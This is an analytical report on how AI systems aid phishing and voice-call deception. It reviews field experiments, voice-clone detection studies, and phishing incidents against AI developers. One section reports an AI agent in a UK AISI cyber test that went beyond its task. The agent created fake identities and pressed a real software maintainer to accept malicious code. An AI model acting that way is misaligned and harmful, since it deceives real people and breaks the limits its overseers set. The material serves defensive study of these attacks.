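Heiding and colleagues recruited participants with flyers on and around university campuses and through university mailing lists, and offered them a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work or study when they signed up. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails based on this information, but didn't mention phishing or say they would record clicks. About 28% of the participants were in technology or computer science.

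The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. One group received an adapted spam email about a workshop that charged a fee. Another received an email the researchers wrote, offering work as a research assistant. The other two received emails from an AI system that used GPT-4o to search the web for each person and summarise the results, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the message. In one of these two groups, the researchers could correct the system's work before the email went out.

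| Email | Clicked | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The counts are inferred from the study's percentages. The study concludes that AI performed on par with human experts, but its groups were too small to establish that. The 95% interval for the difference between AI and the experts runs from about 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to about 28 points in the AI's.

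A mistake in the experts' email adds to the uncertainty. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link covered the rest of the message, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 who received the email as intended, five (38%) clicked. The larger link may have been harder to miss, or the difference may have been chance.

The gap between 12% and the other three rates is too large to be chance, but personalisation may not be the cause. All 24 people in the expert group received the same email, about projects for students of any subject. It did as well as the emails the AI wrote after researching each recipient, so a lure that suited the group was enough. An offer of research work is also more attractive to a student than a workshop with a fee. By their own account, personal details did make people more trusting. About 40% of those who answered the follow-up survey in the AI groups said personalisation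 had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the group that got ordinary phishing.

Some volunteers may never have seen their email. Only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, according to an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Across all four groups, 44 people clicked, which is 44% of the participants and 73% of the active ones. The higher figure is misleading because clicking counted as activity, while someone who read the email, ignored it and never collected the reward would have counted as inactive.

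The AI's research was accurate and useful for 88% of its targets. For another 8% it found the right person but little information, and for 4% it described the wrong person. Participants made the search easier by supplying their affiliation and field, but an attacker targeting a researcher at an AI developer already knows both. The study's sample profile, about one of its authors, describes an interest in AI safety and lists people the author had worked with.

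### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

Many people know this result as Microsoft's. In a summary of its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, Microsoft gives a 54% click-through rate for "AI-automated phishing emails" and calls it a 4.5-fold increase. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quotes the report's comparison figure, 12% for "standard attempts". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeats both rates and adds that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

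Heiding and colleagues published all three figures, and the term "AI-automated", about ten months before Microsoft's report. Three matching numbers are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so Microsoft almost certainly took them from this experiment rather than measuring them in its customers' email.

That makes the figure much weaker than it looks when it is attributed to Microsoft. The 4.5-fold increase comes from 14 clicks compared with three, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.5-fold to 14-fold. The participants had signed up to receive emails tailored to them, but PC Gamer presents the figure as AI's advantage in getting "users" to click.

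### The staff of a German university

Czybik and colleagues had far more participants, none of whom had volunteered. The researchers built their experiment into the compulsory phishing awareness training at TU Braunschweig, where the 7,741 participating staff included researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. Because staff couldn't opt out, the researchers recorded only anonymous totals, so that the university couldn't punish anyone for clicking.

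The automated system started with only a person's email address. It searched the web for the address, condensed the results into a profile, then chose an invented sender and wrote an email to suit that profile. Most of the emails were on academic subjects such as conferences, seminars and collaborations. The search found public information about 4,010 people, or 52% of the staff.

Of these people, 3,310 received an automated email and 600 received generic phishing for comparison. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote emails by hand to the other 100, who were chosen at random. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, and chose from the same invented senders as the AI. The 3,731 people without public information could only receive generic phishing. One generic email was a request to change a password, which the researchers adapted from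 the university's earlier tests. The other was a staff survey written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human, personalised | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI, generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human, generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The study's 10.0% rate for the automated emails is clicks divided by emails sent, while its other three rates are clicks divided by emails delivered. Dividing by emails delivered gives 10.4% for the automated emails, so the slip makes the AI look slightly less effective than it was.

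The human writer did more than twice as well as the AI with the same kind of information. The human rate is based on only 99 emails, so its 95% interval is 17% to 34%, still well above the AI's rate. One person wrote all 99, and another writer might have done better or worse. Czybik and colleagues treat the human rate of 24.2% as an upper bound on what better AI models could achieve, but nothing suggests that an email written in seven minutes is the best possible.

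### Does personalisation triple the click rate?

The study says that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, and elsewhere gives the increase as 2.74 times. The 2.74 figure compares all the personalised emails, including human-written ones, with all the generic ones. Excluding the human-written emails lowers it to 2.6. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by the institute where several of the researchers work, gives both "three times as effective" and an increase of 2.4 times.

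A bigger problem is that the two kinds of email mostly went to different people. About 85% of the generic emails that arrived went to staff with no public information. Those staff opened the link in 3.6% of the generic emails they received, compared with 5.9% for staff with a public profile. People without a profile may be less active users of their university accounts. Emails to them also failed to arrive more often, which suggests some of the addresses were out of use.

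The 600 people who had a profile but received a generic phishing email allow a fairer comparison. The researchers divided everyone with a profile into three groups by the length of their AI-written profile, then randomly chose 200 people from each group to receive one of the two generic emails.

| Profile | AI, personalised | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
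| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All three | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Among people with a profile, the automated emails got 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones, with a 95% interval from about 1.25 to 2.5. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the headline suggests. The automated emails also had 1.5 to 2 times the click rate of the university's own tests in 2024, which used password lures and had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%.

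Even 1.8 may overstate the effect of the personal details, because the lures differed too. The personalised emails mostly offered something interesting to an academic, whereas the generic ones asked people to change a password or fill in a survey. The lure alone made a large difference at San Diego. Nobody at Braunschweig received a conference invitation without personal details, which would have separated the two effects. The closest test is the shared expert email in Heiding's experiment, which did as well as the individually researched ones.

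The gap between the human and AI writers is better evidence that the content of a personalised email matters, because both wrote to people with public profiles, posed as the same senders and chose similar subjects.

### Why people with the longest profiles clicked least

The people with the longest AI-written profiles clicked on 6.3% of the AI's emails, half the rate of everyone else. Personalised emails worked barely better on them than generic ones. This is surprising, because more information should make an email more convincing. It matters for AI developers because their researchers often have long publication lists and personal websites.

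Czybik and colleagues blame the AI models, which paraphrased more and strayed from the subject when they had a lot of material, making the emails vaguer. The researchers support this explanation with three measures of word overlap.

One similarity score compares the source material with the profile the AI wrote from it. At the 60th percentile, the score fell from 0.4 for short profiles to 0.28 for medium ones and 0.2 for long ones. Click rates for short and medium profiles were almost the same, so the larger drop, from 0.4 to 0.28, had no visible effect on clicks.

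The median share of the profile's words that reappeared in the email was 18% for short and medium profiles and 17% for long ones. Because long profiles contain more words, the emails based on them may even have included more material from the profile. The last measure, the overlap between the most common words in the profile and the email, was lowest for long profiles, but it was higher for medium profiles than for short ones. The AI's vagueness may well be part of the explanation, but these measures don't establish it.

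The recipients may also have differed in seniority. People with long profiles are probably more senior, and a professor who gets unsolicited conference invitations every week has learned to delete them. Familiarity with these invitations would explain the result. General caution wouldn't, because this group clicked on generic phishing about as often as the others did, although there were only ten such clicks. If familiarity is the reason, an email on a different subject might have worked much better on the same people.

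The study doesn't break down the 24 clicks on the hand-written emails by length of profile, which could have helped to settle this. If the human writer also did worst with people who had long profiles, the recipients would be the likelier explanation.

Whatever the cause, people with short profiles at Braunschweig were the most likely to click, so cutting a long public profile down to a short one might not protect anyone. This complicates the advice from Czybik and colleagues, who recommend that organisations publish fewer unnecessary details about their staff, and from Heiding and colleagues, who suggest removing information that helps only an attacker. Having no public information did prevent this attack, because the system had no details to use, but few researchers who publish papers could manage that.

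Some details are probably more useful to an attacker than others. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports that, in a study at Brigham Young University, messages that mentioned a coworker were 2.3 times as likely to get a click as messages from a generic organisation. Published papers name a researcher's coworkers, and a company can't easily remove those names from the public record.

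### Warned staff, open filters and small models

BIFOLD argues that AI phishing would do better outside the study. Some features of the experiment support that, but others don't.

A week before the test emails began, all staff received a message about the coming phishing exercise, with links to training material. It told them to delete suspicious emails and not to click, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. This must have lowered the click rates. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which unwarned people clicked more. But the warning could also have widened the gap between personalised and generic emails. Someone on the lookout for phishing can easily spot a password notice like the ones in previous tests, but has more trouble with an invitation that fits their job. So an attack without warning would probably get more clicks, but the advantage of personalisation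 might be smaller than 1.8.

As is usual in phishing simulations, the university set its spam filter to let the test emails through. This probably raised the click rates very little, because when the researchers tested 3,949 of their emails on the university's commercial filter, it flagged only one.

Language models may make better filters. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were. It flagged all 51 AI-written emails from their experiment and 97% of a set of 363 phishing emails. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the 51, so performance depends heavily on the model. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which would make the filter unusable in an office. Genuine invitations from strangers would be the hardest to classify because they look just like the emails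 in these experiments.

The Braunschweig system ran on small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, because the university's privacy rules prohibited online services and a cautious attacker might avoid them too. Using small models lowered the click rate. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, although the researchers didn't measure whether people clicked more. The system also read only the first five search results for each person and skipped sites such as LinkedIn that are harder to search automatically.

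The participants had received regular phishing training, which BIFOLD lists as another reason to expect higher rates elsewhere. But the trials in San Diego and at the US financial technology firm suggest that the training made little difference.

### Why one study found 54% and the other 10%

Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive tailored emails from strangers and were expecting them, while the Braunschweig staff had recently been reminded to delete anything suspicious. Many of the volunteers were also students, who find offers of research work unusually attractive. The Braunschweig staff included administrators and technicians, and some may have been on holiday.

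Heiding's volunteers clicked on ordinary phishing about three times as often as the Braunschweig staff (12% against 4%), and on human experts' emails about twice as often (54% against 24%). So the differences between the audiences, including how well the lures suited them, probably account for roughly a factor of two or three in click rates.

The rates for AI-written emails differ by a factor of five. A factor of about two within that difference probably reflects the better models and more thorough research in Heiding's experiment. This estimate is very approximate, since the 12% rests on three clicks and the 24% on one person's writing.

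For an employer, 10% is a better starting point than 54%, because it comes from employees at work who hadn't asked for the emails. But weak models wrote those emails. Doubling the rate to allow for better models gives about 21%, close to the 24% that the human writer achieved with the same staff. So 20% to 25% is a reasonable guess for a well-made personalised email to university employees, whether a person or a good AI model wrote it.

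The difference between these rates matters most when an attacker has few targets. Suppose ten employees with public profiles each receive an email and respond independently. At the Braunschweig rates, the chance of at least one click is 45% with generic phishing, 67% with the automated emails and 94% with the human-written ones. With fifty recipients, all three chances are above 95%.

Both experiments counted only clicks, and nobody tried to collect passwords.

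### What personalisation costs

In a trial on four people, Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per target to research and write an email by hand. Their AI system needed no human time and cost about four cents per email. Having a person check each AI-written email took just under three minutes. The click rate was two percentage points higher with checking, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

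The Braunschweig system was slightly cheaper. Processing 4,010 people took about 50 hours on one rented graphics chip and cost roughly $100, plus $20 for web searches. This comes to $0.03 per email, or about $0.29 per click. The human writer spent 29 minutes of work per click.

Building the system is the larger expense. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours to build, worth about $16,000 at a machine learning engineer's wage. In that time, a person working at the researchers' pace could have written about 460 personalised emails by hand.

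So automation changes little for an attacker who targets a small group. If 200 people at an AI developer have access to the model weights, writing to all of them by hand would take about 113 hours, or three working weeks. Anyone serious about stealing a frontier model can spend that long, and the Braunschweig results suggest that a skilled writer's emails may work better than automated ones. Automation matters more for an attack on a wide group, such as a whole workforce with its contractors and suppliers. Writing to 5,000 people by hand would take more than 2,800 hours at the same pace, while automated emails would cost $150 to $200 once the system existed.

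The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable concerns ordinary criminals and comes from a model with several assumed inputs. Heiding and colleagues multiplied their click rates by an assumed gain of $136 per successful attack. They found no credible figure for the share of phishing clicks that earn the attacker money, so they used conversion rates of 0.6% to 7.9% from marketing.

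In the 2024 version, an attacker who works in a low-wage country and has the highest conversion rate earned about $339 an hour with AI and $6 without it, a ratio of about 55. The 2026 version assumes a lower local wage, and the same case gives $342 and $9, a ratio of 36. The ratio is unstable because the profit from hand-written phishing is close to zero. AI is clearly more profitable in both versions, but the exact ratio means little, especially for the theft of model weights, which could be worth vastly more than $136.

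### Newer models

The models in both experiments were out of date by late 2026, and no field test of a model released that year appears to have published click rates. The Brigham Young study made the news in September 2026, but it began about three years earlier and used GPT-4, according to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026). It found that AI-written messages fooled people 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%. Participants supplied personal information, cybersecurity students used it to write messages with and without AI, and the recipients rated how convincing the messages were. Those ratings are a poor measure of what people do with an unexpected email at work.

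Two other recent papers also measured opinions. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate AI-written emails that drew on social media posts, and says that testing such emails on their real targets "raises substantial ethical concerns". *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) gave an AI increasing amounts of workplace information and asked people how they would respond to its messages. It describes the Braunschweig experiment as the closest comparison under real conditions.

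Newer models should at least fix the weaknesses Czybik and colleagues describe, such as profiles that mix up two people and emails that leave out useful details. That would bring the automated emails closer to the human writer's 24%. It is harder to guess whether they would far exceed it, because some recipients never open the message and others have no interest in any invitation.

Letting the AI continue the conversation might make a larger difference. In both experiments the AI sent one email and would not have answered a recipient who wrote back with a question. The people who complied in the IRS and Twente tests were talking to someone who could reply.

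## Phone calls made by AI

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, an AI system that phones people and holds the whole conversation without human help. In an experiment, 124 of 240 people (52%) gave it sensitive company information. The company and its secrets were invented, so the result is better evidence of how much explicit rules help than of how often real employees would give such information to a caller.

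### How the experiment worked

ViKing combined four commercial services. One placed the call, another transcribed the person's speech, an LLM (GPT-4 Turbo) wrote the reply, and the last read it aloud in a ready-made synthetic voice. The system is old by AI standards. It did not process incoming speech while it was talking, and it often interrupted people who were spelling out a password one character at a time.

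The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. All had English as their main language and had agreed to studies that involve deception. Each played the secretary of a fictitious company, could consult its details throughout, and took three calls. Two of the callers were harmless, such as a courier who needed the address. The other, who could call first, second or third, posed as someone with a reason to ask for the chief executive's direct number, or for the secretary's login or social security number. Participants didn't know that the callers were automated.

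The researchers ran the experiment four times, with 60 new people and stronger instructions each time. The two middle counts below come from the study's breakdown of failed calls.

| Level | Instructions | Disclosed | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be professional | 46 of 60 | 77% | 65–86% |
| 2 | Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% | 46–70% |
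| 3 | The same, with examples of what is confidential | 23 of 60 | 38% | 27–51% |
| 4 | A stronger warning, saying the company had suffered such calls before | 20 of 60 | 33% | 23–46% |

The four groups took part one after another instead of being assigned at random, so they may have differed in other ways. Such differences are unlikely to explain a drop from 77% to 33%. The last drop, from 38% to 33%, could easily be chance.

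### Which rules helped

The same breakdown shows what people gave away at each level. Twenty people in each group got each request.

| Requested | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's number | 18 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
| Social security number | 14 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Login | 14 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The general rule at level 2 reduced disclosures of logins and social security numbers but hardly affected disclosures of the phone number. Most people already know that a password is confidential, so a reminder to protect confidential information may be enough to make them think of it. A phone number is less obviously confidential, and disclosures of it fell from 17 to 8 only when the instructions listed direct phone numbers as an example. With 20 people per group, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 17 to 8 is unlikely to be.

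This suggests that a company's rules should list the information that staff would otherwise give out to be helpful. At an AI developer, this might include who administers a particular server, which an attacker could use to make the next call more convincing.

Examples also changed how people said no. At level 2, five people refused outright and 16 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call. At level 3, 25 refused and 11 put the caller off. Some who refused cited company policy. An explicit rule may make refusing less awkward, because the employee can cite it instead of accusing the caller of lying. That would have been useful to the IRS employees who doubted the caller but complied anyway.

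Even so, six of the 20 people with the strongest warning gave away the login. They had watched the instructions shortly before the calls, and the effect of the warning at Twente seemed to wear off within two weeks. A rule that an employee read during induction would therefore probably work less well than these figures suggest.

### Fake secrets and a paid role

Participants had nothing to lose by giving away an invented password. Their assigned job was to help callers, and at level 1 nobody had told them to keep anything secret. These conditions probably raised the rates, especially the 77%. Real employees can also ask a nearby colleague.

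Other features of the study may have lowered the success rates. People who sign up for studies involving deception have reason to expect a trick, and the stronger instructions came close to telling them there would be one. Four of the 116 failures were due to technical faults in ViKing. Figueiredo and colleagues say that their results don't carry over directly to the real world.

The experiment also had no human callers, so it can't show whether ViKing was better or worse than a person. ViKing's 52% success rate is within the 35% to 71% range that human callers achieved at the IRS, but those employees were at work and believed that the request was real. The researchers left out people who let the calls go to an answering machine, so the 52% covers only people who answered.

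Education had no measurable effect on whether participants disclosed information, and 95% of them rated themselves as at least competent with technology. These results are mildly discouraging for AI developers, though rating oneself competent is very different from working as a security engineer.

### Can people hear that a caller is an AI?

About two-thirds of ViKing's participants rated the calls as realistic, but by then they knew the callers were automated. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether listeners could tell AI voices from human ones. The researchers played 22 listeners the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 scam calls. AI voices read eight of them, and people read the same texts for the other eight. On average, listeners classified six of the 16 clips correctly (37.5%), fewer than the eight expected from guessing.

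A score below chance suggests that listeners relied on misleading cues. They paid attention to pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI voices reproduced. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The human speakers were reading from scripts with the hesitations written in, which may have made them sound less natural than people who hesitate spontaneously. The study used only two AI voices and two human ones, so four other voices might have produced a score above 50%. It is good evidence that people can be confidently wrong, but it doesn't reliably measure how often they are.

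Larger studies mostly find that listeners do somewhat better than chance. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that accuracy was between 60% and 80% in many earlier experiments on cloned voices, which imitate a particular person. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a test in which 529 English and Mandarin speakers classified 73% of recordings correctly. But in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic, and these listeners did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech. They still rated synthetic recordings differently from real ones for qualities such as clarity and expressiveness, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising what it meant.

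*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, which is the most relevant result for an office. They recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones sounded realistic. They didn't sound more human than real people, but an attacker doesn't need them to.

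Like the volunteers in laboratory phishing tests, all these listeners were on the lookout for fakes, so employees at work would probably do worse.

### Why calling back works better than listening

Training might make people somewhat better at recognising AI voices, but they would have to improve enormously for the skill to be useful at work. Suppose one in 100 calls to a company's staff comes from an AI impersonator, and employees judge both fake and genuine calls with 73% accuracy. Out of 1,000 calls, they would correctly suspect about seven of the ten fakes and wrongly suspect about 267 genuine callers. About 97% of their suspicions would be mistaken, and they would soon stop acting on them. Fakes are probably much rarer than one in 100, so an even larger share of suspicions would be mistaken.

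Newer voice models may also lack the flaws that the training taught people to listen for. Even perfect detection of AI voices would not protect employees from human callers who lie, like those who called staff at the IRS and Twente.

Calling back lets an employee verify a caller without judging the voice. The employee ends the call, looks up the supposed caller in the company directory and rings that number. An attacker can clone a manager's voice and fake the displayed number, but the employee's call still goes to the real manager. The check works equally well against human callers. It fails if the attacker has altered the directory or taken over the manager's phone number, as the help-desk cases showed.

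The ViKing study provides a little evidence that people will interrupt a call in this way. Of the 116 participants who didn't give away the information, 48 put off the request, usually by suggesting a transfer or an email to the company's general address, and ViKing hung up. The study calls this a callback procedure, but nobody rang a known number. A transfer also passes the request to a colleague, who may be easier to fool. The researchers had set ViKing up not to insist too much, so a pushier caller might have persuaded some of these people.

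The effect of a call-back rule on the success rate depends on which employees follow it. If 80% of employees called back, regardless of how trusting they were, a 52% success rate would fall to about 10%. But the employees who skip the check are probably those most willing to help a stranger, so the real reduction would be smaller. A company can get closer to the full benefit by preventing staff from completing a sensitive request until they have recorded a call-back. It would also have to tell managers to accept being called back without complaint.

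### An AI agent with fake identities

In ViKing, people told the AI whom to call and what to obtain. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive real people online, not by phone, although nobody had asked it to. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of a test in which AISI asked the company's Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access by design, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

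In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026), the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It created several fake identities and used them to press a project maintainer, who could approve changes, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's technical report, writes that a second account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code after someone had publicly called it malware.

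Nobody appears to have been deceived. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and ran it in an isolated environment to examine it, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

The incident is not enough to estimate a susceptibility rate. If the agent approached three people and fooled none, the true success rate could be as high as about 63%. Software maintainers are also unusually well placed to spot bad code.

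Employees who want a second opinion on a request need to choose whom to ask, because a reviewer who turns up unprompted to support the request may be part of the same attack. Call-back verification meets this requirement because the employee picks the number.

The agent may not have recognised its targets as real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and recklessness as the main failures and says the design of the tests contributed.

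Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports Anthropic's finding that newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that also created fake identities, though no real people were involved. Staff at AI developers work with such agents every day, often before release and sometimes with safeguards off, so a model under test might try to manipulate them without an outside attacker directing it.

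### More calls, more patience, more languages

Automation would help an attacker even if AI callers were no more persuasive than people. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of a successful ViKing call at $0.50 for the least-warned group and $1.16 for the most-warned. Multiplying each figure by that group's success rate gives just under 40 cents per attempted call.

At ViKing's lowest success rate, 33%, an attacker who reaches five people has an 87% chance of at least one success, assuming the outcomes are independent. A human caller can reach five people in an afternoon. The low cost of AI calls matters more when most people don't answer. If one in five answers and a third of those comply, each call has a 6.7% chance of success. Ten calls then give about an even chance of at least one success, and fifty calls give a 97% chance for less than $20.

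An automated system can also make those fifty calls at once. The IRS auditors planned to take a day or two to make 100 calls, which is long enough for an early report to protect the people called later. Simultaneous calls could be over before even a security team as fast as Cloudflare's had warned the staff. But they would be conspicuous in an open-plan office, so a careful attacker might spread them out.

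An AI caller doesn't get tired or discouraged, and it can try the same person again next week with a different story. It is less clear whether this persistence makes an attack more likely to succeed. Longer ViKing calls succeeded slightly less often, which the researchers attribute to people having more time to become suspicious. However, ViKing was set up to end the call once it had the information, so successful calls would tend to be shorter anyway. In the AISI incident, the agent tried over more than 30 hours to get its code accepted, and the maintainer still refused. But an AI system could, at little cost, spend several months building a friendly relationship with a target, which takes a person a great deal of time.

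Language may matter most for companies with offices in several countries. To pose as a local colleague, a criminal group needs to speak the language well, and synthetic voices make this much easier. Accent may matter too, as Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which a caller's accent affected people's susceptibility. In one of the experiments reviewed in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, native speakers were better at recognising clones in their own language, so people who work in a second language may be at a particular disadvantage. ViKing was tested only in English, on people whose main language was English, so its success rates may not hold for calls in other languages or for people working in a second language.

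## Known attempts to deceive people at AI developers

The best-documented attempts to deceive people at AI developers and their suppliers used email, text messages and job applications, not AI-made calls. In 2024 a suspected Chinese group emailed OpenAI staff, but the company's filter kept the messages out of their work accounts. In 2025 attackers stole data about OpenAI's customers from a supplier whose staff had received deceptive texts. In 2026 a group linked to China posed as an Anthropic employee, and Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities. None of the public accounts gives enough information to calculate a susceptibility rate.

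### A ChatGPT user who needed help

OpenAI learned in May 2024 that someone was sending malicious emails to the work and personal addresses of some of its employees. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the tip came from an outside source whose security team had seen the emails. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user asking for support and attached a file. Opening it would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages and, in the background, started a program that gave the attacker control of the computer.

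Proofpoint's *Security Brief* describes a campaign in the same month against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading US AI organisation. The brief doesn't name the organisation, but this is almost certainly the campaign OpenAI describes, not a second one. Both reports give the same group and attachment name, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email.

OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. The company calls the emails "failed attempts to compromise employee accounts". But corporate filters don't cover personal email, and OpenAI doesn't say separately whether the messages to personal addresses arrived or whether anyone opened the attachment. For those accounts, it probably had to rely on what employees told it. That is weaker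 evidence than filter records, because someone who opened the file would have seen a harmless-looking document and might not have noticed anything wrong.

This case provides no evidence about how the staff would have reacted, because the filter stopped the work emails before anyone could respond to them. Even if nine people had read the email and ignored it, the true susceptibility rate could be as high as about 28%. A rough estimate for a well-made personalised email at a university is that 20% to 25% of people click. If nine people had read this email and each had that chance of falling for it, the chance of at least one success would have been about 87% to 92%. The real chance was probably lower, since opening an attachment and running what is inside takes more steps than clicking a link. Still, the filter may well have mattered more than anyone's judgement.

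Proofpoint considered the malware unsophisticated but the targeting extremely narrow. Almost all the addresses the group used across its campaigns appeared to be publicly available. The sender also expressed interest in being put in touch with "technical personnel". If a recipient had forwarded the message, an engineer would have received it from a colleague and been much more likely to trust it than an email from a stranger.

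Proofpoint thinks the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but it couldn't tie the campaign to a particular state's objective with high confidence. It notes that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May about US efforts to limit Chinese access to the technology. Proofpoint first saw the malicious file that day, so the report is very unlikely to have prompted the attack. Fiegerman (2024) points out in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations of this kind.

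The group also used ChatGPT. OpenAI found accounts on the same infrastructure whose users had asked for variations on a job recruitment message, topics that would interest government employees and attachment names that filters wouldn't block. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that its 2024 models had given the group nothing it couldn't have found elsewhere.

### Text messages to a supplier's staff

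OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to analyse how people used the website for its API, which lets other companies' programs use its models. On 8 November 2025, Mixpanel detected a smishing (text-message phishing) campaign. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* lists the company's next steps, including ending all active logins, replacing compromised credentials and resetting every employee's password.

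The statement doesn't give the number of employees who received a text or the number who fell for one, or explain how the texts led to the intrusion. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* notes that the company shared no technical information, but SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that the hackers used a phishing text to compromise some of Mixpanel's internal systems. Mixpanel had to replace compromised credentials, so at least one employee probably gave theirs away.

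The attackers exported names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account or organisation numbers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data covered some API users and a limited number of ChatGPT users, and included no passwords, API keys or chats. Mixpanel learned of the export on 9 November but didn't give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day, at least 17 days after the attackers took the data.

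OpenAI told its customers to watch for convincing phishing emails that used the stolen details. The details could also help someone deceive OpenAI's staff, because an attacker posing as a user who needs help is more believable with a real account number. OpenAI hasn't reported that anyone did this. It stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them.

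This attack succeeded, but it only loosely counts as an attack on an AI developer. The texts went to Mixpanel's employees, and the breach affected several of its customers, so the attackers may not have been interested in OpenAI. OpenAI was affected as a customer of the breached company, much as Okta was in the Twilio breach.

### Borrowed names in AI policy

In February 2026, someone posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank and asked for feedback on the military use of Claude, then a subject of public dispute. Markovic (2026) reports in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* that Proofpoint traced the email to a China-aligned group it calls TA419.

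Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) revealed that the group returned in July with other identities. It posed first as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The emails invited experts to join a fake advisory committee or contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls.

The first email contained no malicious link, so a filter had little to detect. The attackers sent a link only to people who replied, who by then had already decided that the correspondence was genuine. The link led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page that relayed passwords and codes, as in the 2022 attacks. The page could then copy the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, and the attackers could have used it to get access without logging in again.

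*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of targets at fewer than ten. Nobody has published how many replied or entered a password. According to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026), Proofpoint identified no victims and didn't state whether the group had taken over any accounts. Proofpoint also didn't link the group directly to the Chinese government.

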